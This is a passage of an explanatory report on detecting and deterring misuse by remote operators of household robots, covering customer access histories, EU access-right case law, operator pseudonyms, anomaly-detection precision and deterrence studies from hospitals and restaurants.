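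Customers start to ignore notices once they become routine. A customer with a session every weekday would get about 260 a year, nearly all about sessions she had booked herself. Denmark's health service deals with this by sending a patient a letter only if a general practitioner or specialist with no treatment relation to her has opened her record, according to *Nationwide citizen access to their health data* (2017). Software infers the relation from hospital admissions, payments to general practitioners and referrals.

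A robot company could similarly send an immediate notice when someone connects without a booking, adds a household account, disables the blur or opens a recording, and put everything else in a monthly summary. An intruder who can create a false booking would avoid triggering the notice about unbooked connections, so the company should send confirmation of each booking to every adult in the household, not just to the account that made it.

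A customer needs a replay to check what an operator did during a session she approved. She would be a good reviewer because she knows which envelope came from the clinic and which drawer the socks belong in. But few people will regularly spend half an hour watching a robot fold their laundry. The company can mark the moments when the robot changed rooms, the blur turned off or the camera stayed still for several seconds. She might then watch only two minutes of a 27-minute recording.

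### What existing histories have found

Estonia's data tracker is one of the longest-running national systems. Since 2017, residents have been able to log in to a state portal and see queries about their personal information. Only four major agencies took part when e-Estonia described the tracker. ERR's *Valitsus liigub andmejälgija kohustuslikuks muutmisega edasi* reports that 22 databases had joined voluntarily by 2026, when the government approved a bill to make participation compulsory and extend it to about 300 more. The justice and digital minister, Liisa Pakosta, said the tracker had helped to expose several misuses and a cyberattack, though ERR gives no count.

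Maarja Kirss of the Estonian Data Protection Inspectorate told Plantera, in *With the data tracker, visibility prevents misuse*, that her office receives over 3,000 inquiries a year and that questions outnumber complaints. Those inquiries cover all data protection matters, so the number that began with somebody reading the tracker is unknown. Kirss regards the tracker as preventive, although the penalty for a doctor who looks up a neighbour is typically no more than €100.

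Estonia's treatment of bank data is a more useful example for a robot company. In July 2025 the Chancellor of Justice, an independent official, found that agencies had been accessing confidential bank data without a proper legal basis. Parliament then let investigators use the bank data register only if, from 1 October 2026, account holders could see the queries. ERR News' *Ministry cuts police and ISS access to bank data register over tracker* reports that the Justice Ministry cut off the police and the security service after they missed the deadline. A robot company could adopt the same rule and refuse a video connection to any tool, including maintenance tools, that doesn't log its access in the customer's history.

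Access histories can omit some queries. According to ERR's *Kapo sai loa teha täitmisregistrist julgeoleku tagamisega seotud päringuid*, people learn of police surveillance only after the proceedings end, and they never learn of certain national-security queries. A robot company may face similar limits when police demand footage. It should tell customers in advance which kinds of access the history can leave out, because an empty history will otherwise reassure them more than it should.

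Norwegian patients have a right to know who has accessed their health records, according to *Patient Use and Experience With Online Access to Electronic Health Records* (2020), and Sweden's online record service lets patients see a list of who opened theirs. *Evolving Perspectives on Patient-Accessible Electronic Health Records in Sweden* (2026) reports that the Swedish service had 1.8 million users in January 2025, about one resident in six. Most of them presumably used it for test results and doctors' notes, so probably far fewer have read the list of accesses.

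A survey on the portals would be a poor way to find out how many patients know that the access log exists. *The NORDeHEALTH 2022 Patient Survey* invited portal visitors in Norway, Sweden, Finland and Estonia to answer questions about their online records. Fewer than 2 per cent did so in any country, and over a quarter of those who answered had a health-care education, which probably makes them more likely than most to know about the log.

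In Denmark, auditors regularly check a random sample of log files and find a small number of abuse cases each year, a fraction of which lead to a sentence. *Nationwide citizen access to their health data* doesn't give a comparable figure for patients who read their own logs or received a letter.

Two systems for business customers show what else a robot company could build. Google's Access Transparency gives Google Cloud customers a log of when Google staff accessed their content. Each entry includes the time, the affected resource, a reason and the employee's location, which Google makes less precise for countries where it has few staff. Microsoft's Customer Lockbox asks the customer's administrator to approve a Microsoft engineer's access before it happens. In Microsoft 365, a request expires if nobody answers within 12 hours. Both systems have exceptions, including some legal demands and,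 at Microsoft, emergencies.

These customers, unlike families, often employ people to read logs and can program an alert for any access that doesn't match a support ticket. Google and Microsoft don't appear to publish how often customers have found improper access, so their systems are better evidence that access histories are feasible than that they help customers catch it.

### The chance that somebody notices

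Without published rates, a calculation has to use invented ones. Suppose 5 per cent of the example fleet's customers read their history, and 30 per cent of those would recognise a wrong entry. If an operator abuses one session in one home, the chance that the customer notices is 0.05 × 0.3, or 1.5 per cent. If he does the same in n homes, the chance that at least one customer notices is

1 − (1 − 0.015)ⁿ,

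which is 45 per cent for 40 homes and 95 per cent for 200. One alert customer can expose an operator who has spied on all the others, much as a single caller exposed ADT's technician. The customer whose home was the only one he spied on gets almost no protection.

Notices raise the first number, the share of customers who look. The shares in this table are guesses about each design.

| Design | Customers who look | Notice in 1 home | In 10 homes | In 40 homes |
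|---|---|---|---|---|
| List only | 5% | 1.5% | 14% | 45% |
| Monthly summary | 20% | 6% | 46% | 92% |
| Immediate notice | 60% | 18% | 86% | Over 99% |

Even if every customer checked their access history, a single victim would have only a 30 per cent chance of noticing, because noticing depends on what the entry shows.

The formula also holds only if each abused session is in a different home. If an operator abuses 40 sessions in the same home and the customer never opens her history, the repetition doesn't raise his risk of being caught this way. If 5 per cent of customers read their histories, that risk can't rise above 5 per cent, however often he returns. Operators should therefore not be able to see which customers read their histories, or they could choose the ones who don't.

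Customers are less likely to recognise misuse inside an approved session, because the entry looks normal. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that one abusive session in five is unbooked. If customers who look recognise 90 per cent of the unbooked sessions but only 15 per cent of the misuse in approved ones, the average is still 30 per cent. With the list alone, an operator who misuses sessions in 40 homes has an 84 per cent chance of discovery if the sessions are unbooked, and a 26 per cent chance if they are approved. The history adds least for unbooked sessions, because a program can already find them in the event log. The company should concentrate on raising the 15 per cent rate, for example by marking the doubtful moments in the replay.

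The list exposes about as large a share of abusive sessions as the 2 per cent sampling audit, which needs four reviewers. Customers check it unpaid, but the company has to answer their queries. If immediate notices lead customers to check 60 per cent of the fleet's sessions, and they wrongly query 1 per cent of the honest ones, the company gets about 100 mistaken queries a week, plus about five justified ones if there are four abusive sessions a day. At 15 minutes each, answering them all takes about 26 hours a week. Support staff who see twenty mistaken queries for every justified one may start to assume that customers are always confused, so someone outside the operators' chain of command should decide which queries to close.

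### Other people in the home

A design that protects the household from the operator may also let the account holder spy on other members of the household. A man could use the times and rooms in the robot's history to learn when his wife gets home or whom she brings with her, and a replay would let him watch her.

Separate accounts help prevent one member of a household from using the history to monitor another. Every adult in the home should receive the access notices, and nobody should be able to turn them off for someone else. The history should also list who watched each replay, so that a wife can see, for example, that her husband watched Tuesday afternoon's recording three times. Replays should use the blurred video and not allow downloads. These measures don't protect someone whose partner controls her phone. She may be safer with no replay at all, so the company should let any adult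 in the home disable it.

Guests, cleaners and children have no account, so they need a signal from the robot itself, such as a light that stays on while a person is watching or a spoken announcement when an operator connects. A code printed on the robot's chest could open a page showing whether someone is connected and why. The page shouldn't show past sessions, or any visitor could learn the family's routine. A guest who later wants to know who saw her may not get an answer, because the company may not know which face in the video is hers, and finding out could require the facial recognition that Tau promises not to run.

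### What the law lets a customer ask

Customers in the European Union have a right to some of this information. The leading case, C-579/21, concerned an employee of the Finnish bank Pankki S who was also a customer. In 2014 he learnt that other staff had consulted his customer data several times in November and December 2013, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Every person has the right to know* (2023). He asked for details after the bank had dismissed him.

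On 29 May 2018 he asked the bank who had looked at his data, on what dates and why. SCL's *CJEU says individuals have the right to know when and why* (2023) reports that the bank refused to name the employees because their identities were their own personal data. It did give a reason for the look-ups. He had been the adviser to a customer who was owed money by somebody with his surname, and the bank wanted to know whether he was the debtor. Finland's data-protection ombudsman sided with the bank in 2020. According to the law firm Bird & Bird, the man argued that without the names he could not effectively check whether the look-ups were lawful, and a Finnish court referred the question to the EU's Court of Justice.

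The Court held that he was entitled to the dates and purposes of the consultations, but in principle not to the employees' identities. A person can get the names only if they are essential for exercising her rights, and the employees' rights also count in the decision. Mondaq adds that disclosure may be justified where employees looked without the employer's authority or instructions. An operator who spies for private purposes fits that description well, but the customer may need the operator's name to find out whether he was spying.

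IEU Monitoring explains that the right covered look-ups that predated the General Data Protection Regulation, because he made his request after the law began to apply on 25 May 2018. The look-ups were more than four years old when he made it, so a robot company that deleted its event log after a year could not have answered him. The ruling concerns answers to requests, so it doesn't oblige a company to offer a running history or send notices, and Tau's customers in San Francisco can't rely on it.

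In 2011 the US Department of Health and Human Services proposed a broader right for patients, who could demand an "access report" naming everyone who had opened their electronic record in the previous three years, with the date and time. Hospitals objected that they would have to combine logs from many separate systems for the few patients who would ask, and that naming staff could expose them to harassment. In 2018 the department announced that it intended to withdraw the proposal.

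The American report would have listed names without saying why each person had access. The EU ruling covers purposes but usually not names. The purpose is generally more useful to a robot's owner. If a 3 p.m. session is logged as a repair, she can tell whether her robot had a fault then, but an operator's name will mean nothing to her unless he is someone she knows, such as a former boyfriend.

### Pseudonyms for operators

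Operators have good reason to fear a history that names them, because a customer who misreads an entry could find them online and confront them. They may also resent the scrutiny. In *The Record is Our Work Tool!* (2016), an interview study of Swedish physicians, many doctors felt that the list of accesses showed distrust, and one asked, "Is the patient supposed to act as the police?"

A pseudonym such as K7 protects the operator's identity but lets the customer see that the person who folded her laundry on Tuesday also opened her recording on Saturday. An operator's pseudonym should stay the same within a household but differ between households, so that customers can't trace the operator's shifts by pooling their entries online. The company keeps the list that links pseudonyms to people and opens it for an investigation or a court.

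If the access history lists staff only by codes such as K7, the customer can't tell whether one of them is somebody she knows. To partly make up for this, the company could let her list people who must never operate her robot or open its video, such as a former partner or a neighbour, and check the list against its staff. If she suspects a particular person after a session, an independent reviewer could tell her whether she is right. The reviewer should answer only when the customer gives a reason, since otherwise she could identify K7 by trying one name after another.

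### Who writes the history

The company supplies the history, so a dishonest employee may be able to omit his own access from it. According to the Information System Authority's *Data tracker*, each database owner in Estonia has to build its own connection to the tracker, so citizens depend on the institution they are checking. A robot company can at least generate the history directly from the event log, without letting staff choose what to include. Tree-head proofs can then show the customer that nobody altered her entries, but not that the company logged every connection.

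Customers also benefit from having more than one source of access records. Have I Been Flocked, for example, is an independent site where American drivers can search police licence-plate audit logs. Publishing a robot company's log this way would reveal when families were at home, so an outside tester is a better option. The tester could connect to 50 volunteers' robots, some through the maintenance tools and others through the normal operator station, and ask each volunteer what appeared in the history. If all 50 connections appear, the company can be fairly confident that the history misses fewer than 6 per cent of connections of those kinds.

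## Automatic detection of unusual operator behaviour

Reviewers at the example fleet watch 2 per cent of sessions, and few customers read their access histories. Software can examine all 2,400 daily sessions and flag the ones a person should review. Most flags will still be false, because so few sessions are abusive.

### From a session to a flag

The monitor turns a session's records into measurements, such as the number of seconds the robot spent in the bedroom. It then flags the session if the measurements match a rule or if a score computed from them passes a threshold. A lower threshold catches more abuse but also flags more honest operators.

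| Input | Measurement | Possible abuse | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event log | Repeat visits by one operator to one home | Interest in somebody who lives there | The customer asked for the same operator |
| Event log | Connection at an odd hour | Watching when few colleagues are around | The customer works nights |
| Event log | Session without a job | Looking around for its own sake | An engineer is repairing a fault |
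| Commands | Movement after the task is done | Exploring the home | The robot is returning to its charger |
| Video | Long views of a person | Watching her undress | The robot is handing her a towel |
| Video | Rooms unrelated to the task | Going through belongings | The laundry basket is in the bathroom |

The event log is the easiest input to use, because a program can scan a day's entries in seconds and they contain no pictures. Commands are harder to use, because measuring movement after a task requires the time the task ended, and a "finished" button is poor evidence of that if the operator decides when to press it. Video shows the most, but it takes the most computing and gives one more system access to footage of the home. If the program runs on the blurred recording inside the company's own systems, at least nobody has to see the footage until the program flags something.

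### Fixed rules

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) distinguishes two ways of detecting misuse of a computer system. Signature detection looks for behaviour defined in advance as undesirable, while anomaly detection treats anything unusual as suspect.

Fixed rules belong to the first kind. A robot company might flag any connection without a booking, any employee who opens one home's recordings three times in a month without a case, and any email address attached to more than five households, as the ADT technician's was. Operators can understand and dispute a rule, and the reviewer knows immediately what to check. But a rule detects only the kinds of abuse that somebody anticipated. Hospitals often flag employees who open the records of relatives or co-workers, yet Hedda, Malin and colleagues (2018) note in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Auditing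 Rules for Electronic Health Record Systems* that there has been little scientific study of whether such rules find inappropriate access.

Hoang (2026), in *Adoption and Effectiveness of AI-Based Anomaly Detection for Cross-Provider Health Data Exchange*, tested rules on 500 simulated sessions in which staff opened patient records across eight health care providers. The rules found all 99 planted anomalies, and about 85 per cent of their flags were correct. Isolation Forest, which splits the data at random and flags sessions that end up alone after few splits, raised fewer flags but missed some anomalies. The most telling combination of signs was a provider that didn't match the patient's record and access outside normal hours.

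These figures look good partly because a fifth of the sessions were anomalous. With 99 correct flags, a precision of 85 per cent implies about 17 false flags among the 401 normal sessions, a false-alarm rate of 4.4 per cent. If the example fleet has one abusive session a day, rules with that rate would raise about 105 false flags a day, and precision would fall to 1 per cent.

### Comparison with the operator's past and with peers

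Suppose an operator holds the camera still for more than five seconds about 4 times a session on average, with a standard deviation of 2. If he does it 14 times in one session, that is five standard deviations above his average. A monitor that flags anything beyond three would flag the session, even if nobody had written a rule about still cameras.

An operator who departs from his usual behaviour may have a good reason. If his job was to sort a cabinet of medicines, he had to read the labels, and other operators doing the same job might behave similarly. Comparing him with those peers would clear him. The comparison would also help detect an operator who has spied since his first week, because his own history makes spying look normal. Axelsson warns more generally that an attacker may teach an anomaly detector to accept illegitimate behaviour. Comparison with peers is less useful when only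 two or three people do a job, or when most of them share a bad habit.

*Get Your Workload in Order* mentions methods that hospitals can use to measure how far an employee, or a single access, departs from the usual pattern of collaboration. At a robot company, such a method might flag an operator who opens footage from a home that a different team always serves.

Both comparisons need regular maintenance. *Rising From the Ashes* (2026), a paper on insider detection in ordinary offices, notes that each user's normal behaviour shifts over time and that analysts who know the organisation have to retune the models. For example, an operator who moves from vacuuming to laundry will look like a different person for a few weeks.

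### Matching each access to a reason

*Explanation-Based Auditing* (Fabbri and LeFevre, 2011) describes software that looks for a legitimate reason for each access to a hospital record, so that people need to examine only the accesses it cannot explain.

The software searches for a chain of database entries that leads from the patient to the employee. If Alice had an appointment with Dr Dave, that entry explains why he opened her record. If Dave opened Bob's record and Bob had an appointment with Dr Mike, the chain can run from Bob to Mike, then to the paediatrics department where Mike works, and then to Dave, who also works there. An appointment between Alice and a doctor unconnected to Dave would not explain Dave's access. The paper calls each general pattern an explanation template, and one template can account for thousands of accesses. The software can also discover common templates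 and suggest them to an administrator.

Fabbri and LeFevre tested this on a week of access logs from the University of Michigan Health System, in which 12,000 users opened the records of 124,000 patients about 4.5 million times. A few handwritten templates explained 90 per cent of the accesses. Many of the rest came from people such as nurses, whose names don't appear on appointments. The software therefore grouped employees who tended to open the same patients' records, and found recognisable teams, including one in the cancer centre. With these groups, the templates explained over 94 per cent of accesses on the seventh day.

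Repeat accesses inflate that percentage. In most accesses, the employee had opened the same record before, and the software counted the earlier access as a reason, so a snooper's second look at a record would count as explained. When an employee opened a record for the first time in the log, the basic templates explained only 11 per cent of cases. Adding laboratory, medication and radiology orders, together with the groups, raised this to about 73 per cent. Even with 94 per cent of all accesses explained, a week like this one could leave up to 270,000 unexplained, far too many to review by hand.

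Longer chains can also make an access look legitimate when it should be questioned. To measure this, Fabbri and LeFevre added fake accesses that paired employees and patients at random, and precision dropped as the chains grew longer. Real snooping is probably harder to detect than these random accesses, because snoopers tend to look up people they know, and some of those people will be patients of the snooper's own department.

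The method suits household robots well because a company has far fewer kinds of reason for access to record than a hospital does. Its records can link a customer's booking to a job, the job to the assigned operator, and the operator to the session. For stored video, they can link a complaint to a case and the case to a support employee. The company should not accept "has worked in this home before" as a reason. It also should not accept a ticket that the employee opened himself unless other evidence, such as an error message from the robot, supports it.

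The company can also ask for a reason for each room the robot enters. In the laundry session described earlier, the booking explains the 27 minutes in the living room but not the 40 seconds in the bedroom. This check would catch some abuse during approved sessions, which comparing connections with bookings cannot do, but it would miss an operator who reads a letter on the living-room table.

### Models that read logs or watch video

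Language models can read a booking, a chat message and a list of connections together and explain why something looks suspicious. *An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection* (2025) tested two models on 385 synthetic logs, four of which contained an insider threat. Both models found all four, but one also flagged slightly more than 10 per cent of the ordinary logs, which amounts to roughly 40 false alarms. Accuracy alone is a poor way to judge a monitor, because a program that never flagged anything would have classified about 99 per cent of these logs correctly.

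*OrgForge-IT* (Flynt, 2026) gave ten language models 51 days of records from a simulated company. All ten found both insiders counted in the main ranking, but they differed much more in how often they wrongly escalated innocent employees. In records from before any misconduct began, the best models escalated one of 48 employees and the worst escalated 39.

One of the simulated insiders also tricked a colleague over the phone and then signed in to his account. Every model connected the call with the sign-in, but eight of the ten still listed the colleague as a suspect. The other two, Claude Opus 4.6 and Devstral 2, identified him as the victim because he had kept working normally from his usual device that day. A robot company would also need to work out who was responsible if somebody else used an operator's account. Flynt used a single simulated company with very few offenders, and newer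 models may do better, so the kind of mistake is more informative than how the models ranked.

Video models work in a similar way. *VESSI* (2026), a paper on surveillance and investigations, describes a method called LAVAD, in which one model writes captions for the frames and a language model turns the captions into an anomaly score. The method requires no training on examples of abuse. *Benchmarking Compact VLMs for Clip-Level Surveillance Anomaly Detection Under Weak Supervision* (2026) uses a basic prompt that instructs the model to answer 1 if a clip contains deviant, abnormal or criminal behaviour and 0 if it doesn't.

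That prompt would be nearly useless for detecting operator abuse, because a robot standing beside a table looks neither deviant nor criminal. The model would also need the task, the permitted rooms and the customer's settings as input. It could then compare a caption such as "open drawer in a bedroom" with a booking to fold laundry in the living room.

Test data are a bigger problem. *VESSI* lists several collections, including UCF-Crime, which consists of surveillance footage of events such as fights and burglaries, and VIRAT, which has long scenes of people and vehicles. VANE-Bench tests whether models can find anomalies in synthetic and real clips. Surveillance cameras film the offender, but a robot's operator is never in the picture and can be judged only by where the camera points and what the gripper does. Error rates on crime footage are therefore a poor guide to how often a model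 would detect an operator keeping the camera on a bank statement.

Judging a session in short clips also raises the chance of a false alarm. A half-hour session contains 180 ten-second clips. With a false-alarm rate of only 0.1 per cent per clip, the chance of at least one false alarm in an innocent session is 1 − 0.999¹⁸⁰, or 16 per cent, which would mean almost 400 flagged sessions a day in the example fleet. The number would be lower if false alarms tended to fall in the same sessions. A company that reads an error rate in a paper should check whether it is per frame, clip, session or person.

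### Why most flags are false

If b is the share of sessions that are abusive, h the hit rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

precision = bh / (bh + (1 − b)f).

Suppose one of the fleet's 2,400 daily sessions is abusive, and a monitor has a hit rate of 80 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. On average, it flags 0.8 abusive sessions and 24 innocent ones a day, so its precision is 0.8/24.8, or about 3 per cent. The table assumes, as before, that a reviewer needs 20 minutes for each flag.

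| False-alarm rate | False flags a day | Precision | Reviewer hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 120 | 0.7% | 40 |
| 1% | 24 | 3% | 8.3 |
| 0.1% | 2.4 | 25% | 1.1 |
| 0.01% | 0.24 | 77% | 0.3 |

Raising the hit rate barely improves precision. If the monitor caught every abusive session but still had a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, precision would rise only to 4 per cent. People tend to expect a much higher figure because they overlook how rare abusive sessions are, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy.

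Axelsson worked through the same problem for a small computer network that produced a million log records a day. He assumed two break-ins a day, each affecting ten records, so that one record in 50,000 was part of an attack. Even if a detector caught every attack record and raised only one false alarm per 100,000 records, just 66 per cent of its alarms would be real. He doubted that staff would tolerate a much lower share. He had found no experiments on security staff, but studies of people who monitor power stations and paper mills suggested that most would lose faith in an alarm well before half of its warnings were false.

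A precision of 3 per cent can still be a good use of reviewers' time. Only one session in 2,400 is abusive in a random sample, so a flagged session is about 77 times as likely to be abusive. If reviewers recognise 70 per cent of the abuse they see, checking the flags catches 56 per cent of abusive sessions for 8.3 hours of work a day. The 2 per cent random sample catches 1.4 per cent and requires 24 hours of viewing. This comparison assumes that the monitor flags 80 per cent of abusive sessions and that reviewers stay alert through about 30 false flags for every real one. Uber let alerts go unanswered for months, so a company can't take reviewers' alertness for granted.

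When there are more flagged sessions than reviewers have time to check, the monitor can sort the day's sessions by score so that reviewers start with the highest. If they have four hours, they check the top 12, and a reasonably good scoring method should place an abusive session among them more often than not. Reviewers should still set aside a few reviews for sessions picked at random, as in the sampling audit.

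Ranking a day's sessions after the day ends is easier than raising alarms during it. A live system can't compare a 9 a.m. session with a more suspicious one that may follow at 4 p.m., so it needs a threshold set in advance. *Where the Numbers Come From* (2026), an examination of how researchers test intrusion detectors, makes this distinction and adds that the number of alerts doesn't measure the time analysts spend on them. A reviewer may resolve an alert about a missing booking in two minutes, but a vague report of unusual camera movement could take half an hour.

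The company can also add up the flags for each operator. Over four weeks, an honest operator runs 240 sessions and gets between two and three false flags on average. An operator who commits abuse once every working day gets about 18 flags. If false flags are evenly distributed and independent, the chance that any of 200 honest operators reaches ten is only about 4 per cent. Repeat offenders therefore stand out even when most individual flags are wrong, but an operator who commits abuse once is still hard to distinguish from honest ones.

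### Why published accuracy may not carry over

Researchers seldom have real logs of insider misuse. *Enhancing healthcare information security through VAE-driven anomaly detection in EHR access patterns* describes tests on real hospital audit logs as rare. Researchers usually use the CERT dataset from Carnegie Mellon University instead, which contains simulated emails, sign-ins, web visits and file use by fictional employees. *HBEE* (2026) notes that the dataset has only a small number of labelled offenders and predates many of today's workplace tools.

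In *Chimera* (2025), five security experts rated the realism of insider-threat datasets from 1 to 5. The CERT dataset averaged 1.78, while logs of real people in a staged competition averaged 4.25. *Chimera*'s own data, generated by language models acting as the staff of three companies for a simulated month, averaged 4.20.

The same work trained four detectors on one dataset and tested them on another. It scored them with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when hit rate and precision are both high. The detectors scored between 0.91 and 0.96 when trained and tested on CERT, and between 0.69 and 0.82 when trained and tested on *Chimera*'s own data. When trained on CERT and tested on *Chimera*'s data, they scored about 0.46, because they typically flagged everything. Flagging everything still gave a precision of 30 per cent, which implies that 30 per cent of the test examples were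 attacks. In the example fleet, it would give a precision of 0.04 per cent.

*A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework Combining Multi-Agent Simulation, Layered SIEM Correlation* (2026) reports a useful reduction in false alarms on a version of CERT, from about 80 a day to 6, but it describes CERT, which is synthetic, as a real enterprise dataset. One detector in its comparison raised only 0.42 false alarms a day but found almost no offenders, so a low false-alarm rate means little unless the detection rate is reported with it.

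The way researchers run a test can also make a detector look better than it is. *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (2026) warns against letting information from the test period influence calibration. A robot company would make this mistake if it chose the threshold that best separated March's abusive sessions from the rest and then reported the monitor's performance in March.

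A company can measure the monitor's false-alarm rate from its own data within a week, because nearly all of that week's 16,800 sessions are innocent and almost every flag is therefore false. The hit rate is much harder to measure. If the company has 20 confirmed cases and the monitor flags 16, the estimated hit rate is 80 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56 to 94 per cent. The known cases probably also underrepresent subtle abuse. The staged violations used to test reviewers can also test the monitor, and the random sample can turn up abuse it has missed.

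The tasks operators do will also change. If the company starts offering cooking, operators will look closely at labels and open more cupboards, and a monitor trained on laundry sessions will flag many of these operators. Raising the threshold would reduce the flags but might also miss an operator who opens cupboards out of curiosity, so the company would need a new baseline for each kind of task.

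### Operators whom the monitor flags unfairly

A false-alarm rate of 1 per cent is an average, and some honest operators will have a much higher rate. New operators have no history, and because they work slowly, they more often hold the camera still. An operator with a tremor makes extra small movements, and one with poor eyesight may bring the camera closer to objects. Someone who covers for absent colleagues visits many homes only once each, at irregular hours.

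The Michigan study found this problem among staff with unusual jobs. The departments with the most unexplained accesses included anaesthesiology and a group of nurses who help with intravenous lines throughout the hospital. These staff had good reasons to open the records, but the data didn't explicitly record why each nurse had treated each patient.

Adding up flags makes the unfairness worse. If the monitor wrongly flags 5 per cent of his sessions, the operator with the tremor will get an average of 12 false flags in four weeks. He has about a three in four chance of getting at least ten, a total that would make any other honest operator look highly suspicious. A reviewer who sees only the total could easily mistake the effects of his tremor for a pattern of abuse.

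The company should therefore calculate false-alarm rates separately for new, disabled and relief operators, and compare each operator with others who do the same work. An operator could ask for a different baseline without the reviewers learning the medical reason. Before anyone disciplines an operator, he should see what the monitor flagged and have a chance to explain it. The company can keep the exact threshold secret, since a dishonest operator who knew it could stay just below it.

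### What to do with a flag

The least disruptive response to a flag is to review the recording later, although this is too late to prevent the abuse. The reviewer can look at the booking, watch the flagged minutes twice and ask the operator about them. If the flag was mistaken, the only harm to the customer is another viewing of her home.

A live supervisor can stop abuse as it happens. With 25 flags over a 16-hour day, supervisors would get one or two an hour. The supervisor could open the operator's view, ask, for example, why the robot is in the bedroom, and take over if the answer is poor. The company must keep someone free to respond within a minute or two. That person also sees into the home, so the audit trail should record the supervisor's access too. A supervisor who is a friend of the operator may accept a poor answer.

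An automatic cut-off is fastest, but at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent it would interrupt 24 innocent sessions a day, about 30 for each abusive one. Such an interruption could hurt someone if the robot goes limp or freezes while carrying a pan of hot water or holding a door for a person on crutches.

Research on taking control from remote operators for other reasons suggests a gentler approach. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) considers operators who become unwell from wearing a headset. It recommends that the robot take over gradually and in proportion to the problem, keep its balance, and let the operator regain control afterwards. An attacker should not be able to trigger the handover. *Inferring Operator Emotions from a Motion-Controlled Robotic Arm* (2025) suggests that quickly removing control from an agitated operator could have benefits, but notes that a replacement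 may be hard to find for specialised work such as keyhole surgery. It also warns that losing control unnecessarily could harm an operator's confidence and mental well-being.

A gradual response might begin by limiting the robot's speed and preventing it from entering another room. The operator would still see enough of the video to put down whatever the robot is holding, because blanking the video while he controls the arm could be as dangerous as cutting the connection. A supervisor or the robot's own software could then take over, and the company could disconnect the operator once the robot's hands were empty.

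Automatic blocking is much safer before a session starts than during one. If there is no booking, the system can refuse the connection while the robot is still on its charger. Hospitals hesitate to block staff because overly restrictive access rules can interfere with patient care, as Fabbri and LeFevre point out, but laundry can usually wait while a supervisor checks the booking. The system needs an exception for operators who lose their connection halfway through a job, because refusing to reconnect them could leave the robot stopped mid-task, for example while holding a pan.

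## Whether being recorded deters operators

Telling an operator that he has been flagged can change what he does next. Criminologists call this specific deterrence, and it can't begin until the company has caught someone. Recording may also deter operators who haven't been flagged, which is called general deterrence.

### A warning on the same night

The most striking evidence on specific deterrence comes from a large academic medical centre. In *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees' Unauthorized Access*, Jiang, Culbertson and Bai (2022) followed 444 employees whom the hospital's monitoring system flagged between January and July 2018 for opening patients' records without permission. On the night they were flagged, 219 of them received an email saying that the hospital had identified them as opening a record without a known work-related purpose, and that unauthorised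 access was a privacy violation. The other 225 received no email.

By the end of July, 4 of the warned employees (2 per cent) had made another improper access, compared with 90 (40 per cent) of the others. Those 90 made 326 further improper accesses, an average of 3.6 each, and 27 per cent of these came within ten days of the first.

Luck can't plausibly explain so large a gap, and the hospital later verified that every access was a real breach. But the email mostly stopped people from going back to the same record. In the control group, 313 of the 326 repeat accesses concerned the same patient as before. The other 13 concerned different patients, and one person may have been responsible for all of them. The warned employees improperly opened no other patients' records. An employee who keeps checking her sister's test results may not think of it as spying, and a reminder of the rule may be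 enough to stop her. An operator who picks customers because he enjoys watching them could react differently.

The hospital disciplined nobody until the trial was over, so the email worked without any visible punishment, though its recipients may well have expected some. It is unclear whether the email would keep working once staff learned that no punishment followed.

The trial's main limitation is that it followed only people whom the system had flagged, so it can't show whether monitoring deterred anyone from a first offence. The system would also have missed a warned employee who borrowed a colleague's account for the second look. Jiang and colleagues call the trial nonrandomised but say that the warned employees were randomly selected, and their description of the statistics mentions a comparison of Medicaid costs that seems to belong to a different paper. Culbertson also worked for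 Protenus, which sells this kind of monitoring to hospitals.

The effect of a warning at a robot company would depend on how soon the company detects abuse. Suppose an operator in the example fleet abuses one session a week for 48 working weeks, and stops once he learns that the company has noticed. With the earlier 2 per cent sampling audit, he abuses about 35 sessions in the year on average. If software scans every session and reviewers confirm 56 per cent of the abusive ones, as in the earlier example, he abuses about two.

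The company shouldn't send the warnings automatically. Most flags are false, so honest operators would soon learn to ignore the emails. A reviewer could check each flag first, or the company could replace the warning with a question about why the robot went into the bedroom at 2:20. Some abuse is too serious for an email. An operator who watched a customer undress should lose his access that night. The hospital result is therefore most useful for lesser or ambiguous cases, such as when an operator opens a drawer for no clear reason.

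### Staff whom nobody has caught

General deterrence is harder to measure. If a company doubles its audits and finds twice as many offences, its staff may be behaving as before. Researchers therefore need to vary the monitoring while measuring misconduct the same way throughout.

In *Monitoring, Motivation, and Management*, Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues (2002) varied the monitoring experienced by call-centre employees who asked people for donations. Employees could report pledges that nobody had made, and the company checked by ringing back some of the supposed donors. A significant fraction of employees behaved as "rational cheaters", who misbehave when they expect to gain more than they lose. A substantial proportion did not respond to the changes in monitoring at all, and the difference was related to how employees thought the company treated them in general.

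Audits may not change an employee's behavior, either because he is already honest or because they don't deter him from being dishonest. The robot company needs to worry about the second kind of employee, because it can stop him only by catching and removing him.

A larger study, *Cleaning House* (Pierce, Snow and McAfee, 2013), followed waiters and bartenders through records from 392 restaurants in 38 American states. The restaurants belonged to five chains that installed software to detect theft. In the most common trick, a waiter takes an item off a bill that a customer has already paid, moves it to the bill of a new customer who has ordered the same thing, and keeps the difference. Each week the software sent managers a report of suspicious transactions with the waiters' names.

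The restaurants got the software at different times, depending on the vendor's installation schedule. The timing had little to do with how much theft a restaurant had, although it wasn't randomly assigned. The vendor also ran the software on old sales records, so the researchers could count theft the same way before and after managers began receiving reports.

Flagged theft fell by about $24 a week per restaurant, or 22 per cent. The fall grew from $7 in the first month to $48 in the third, although Pierce and colleagues caution that the third month covers a somewhat different group of restaurants. Few managers seem to have fired anyone, since training a replacement is expensive and they would have had to dismiss a large share of their staff. Most apparently announced the new system or let word spread. Theft fell among employees who stayed, so turnover alone doesn't explain the drop. Employees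 previously flagged for theft were more likely to leave, but seldom within two weeks of a report, which suggests that they left by choice.

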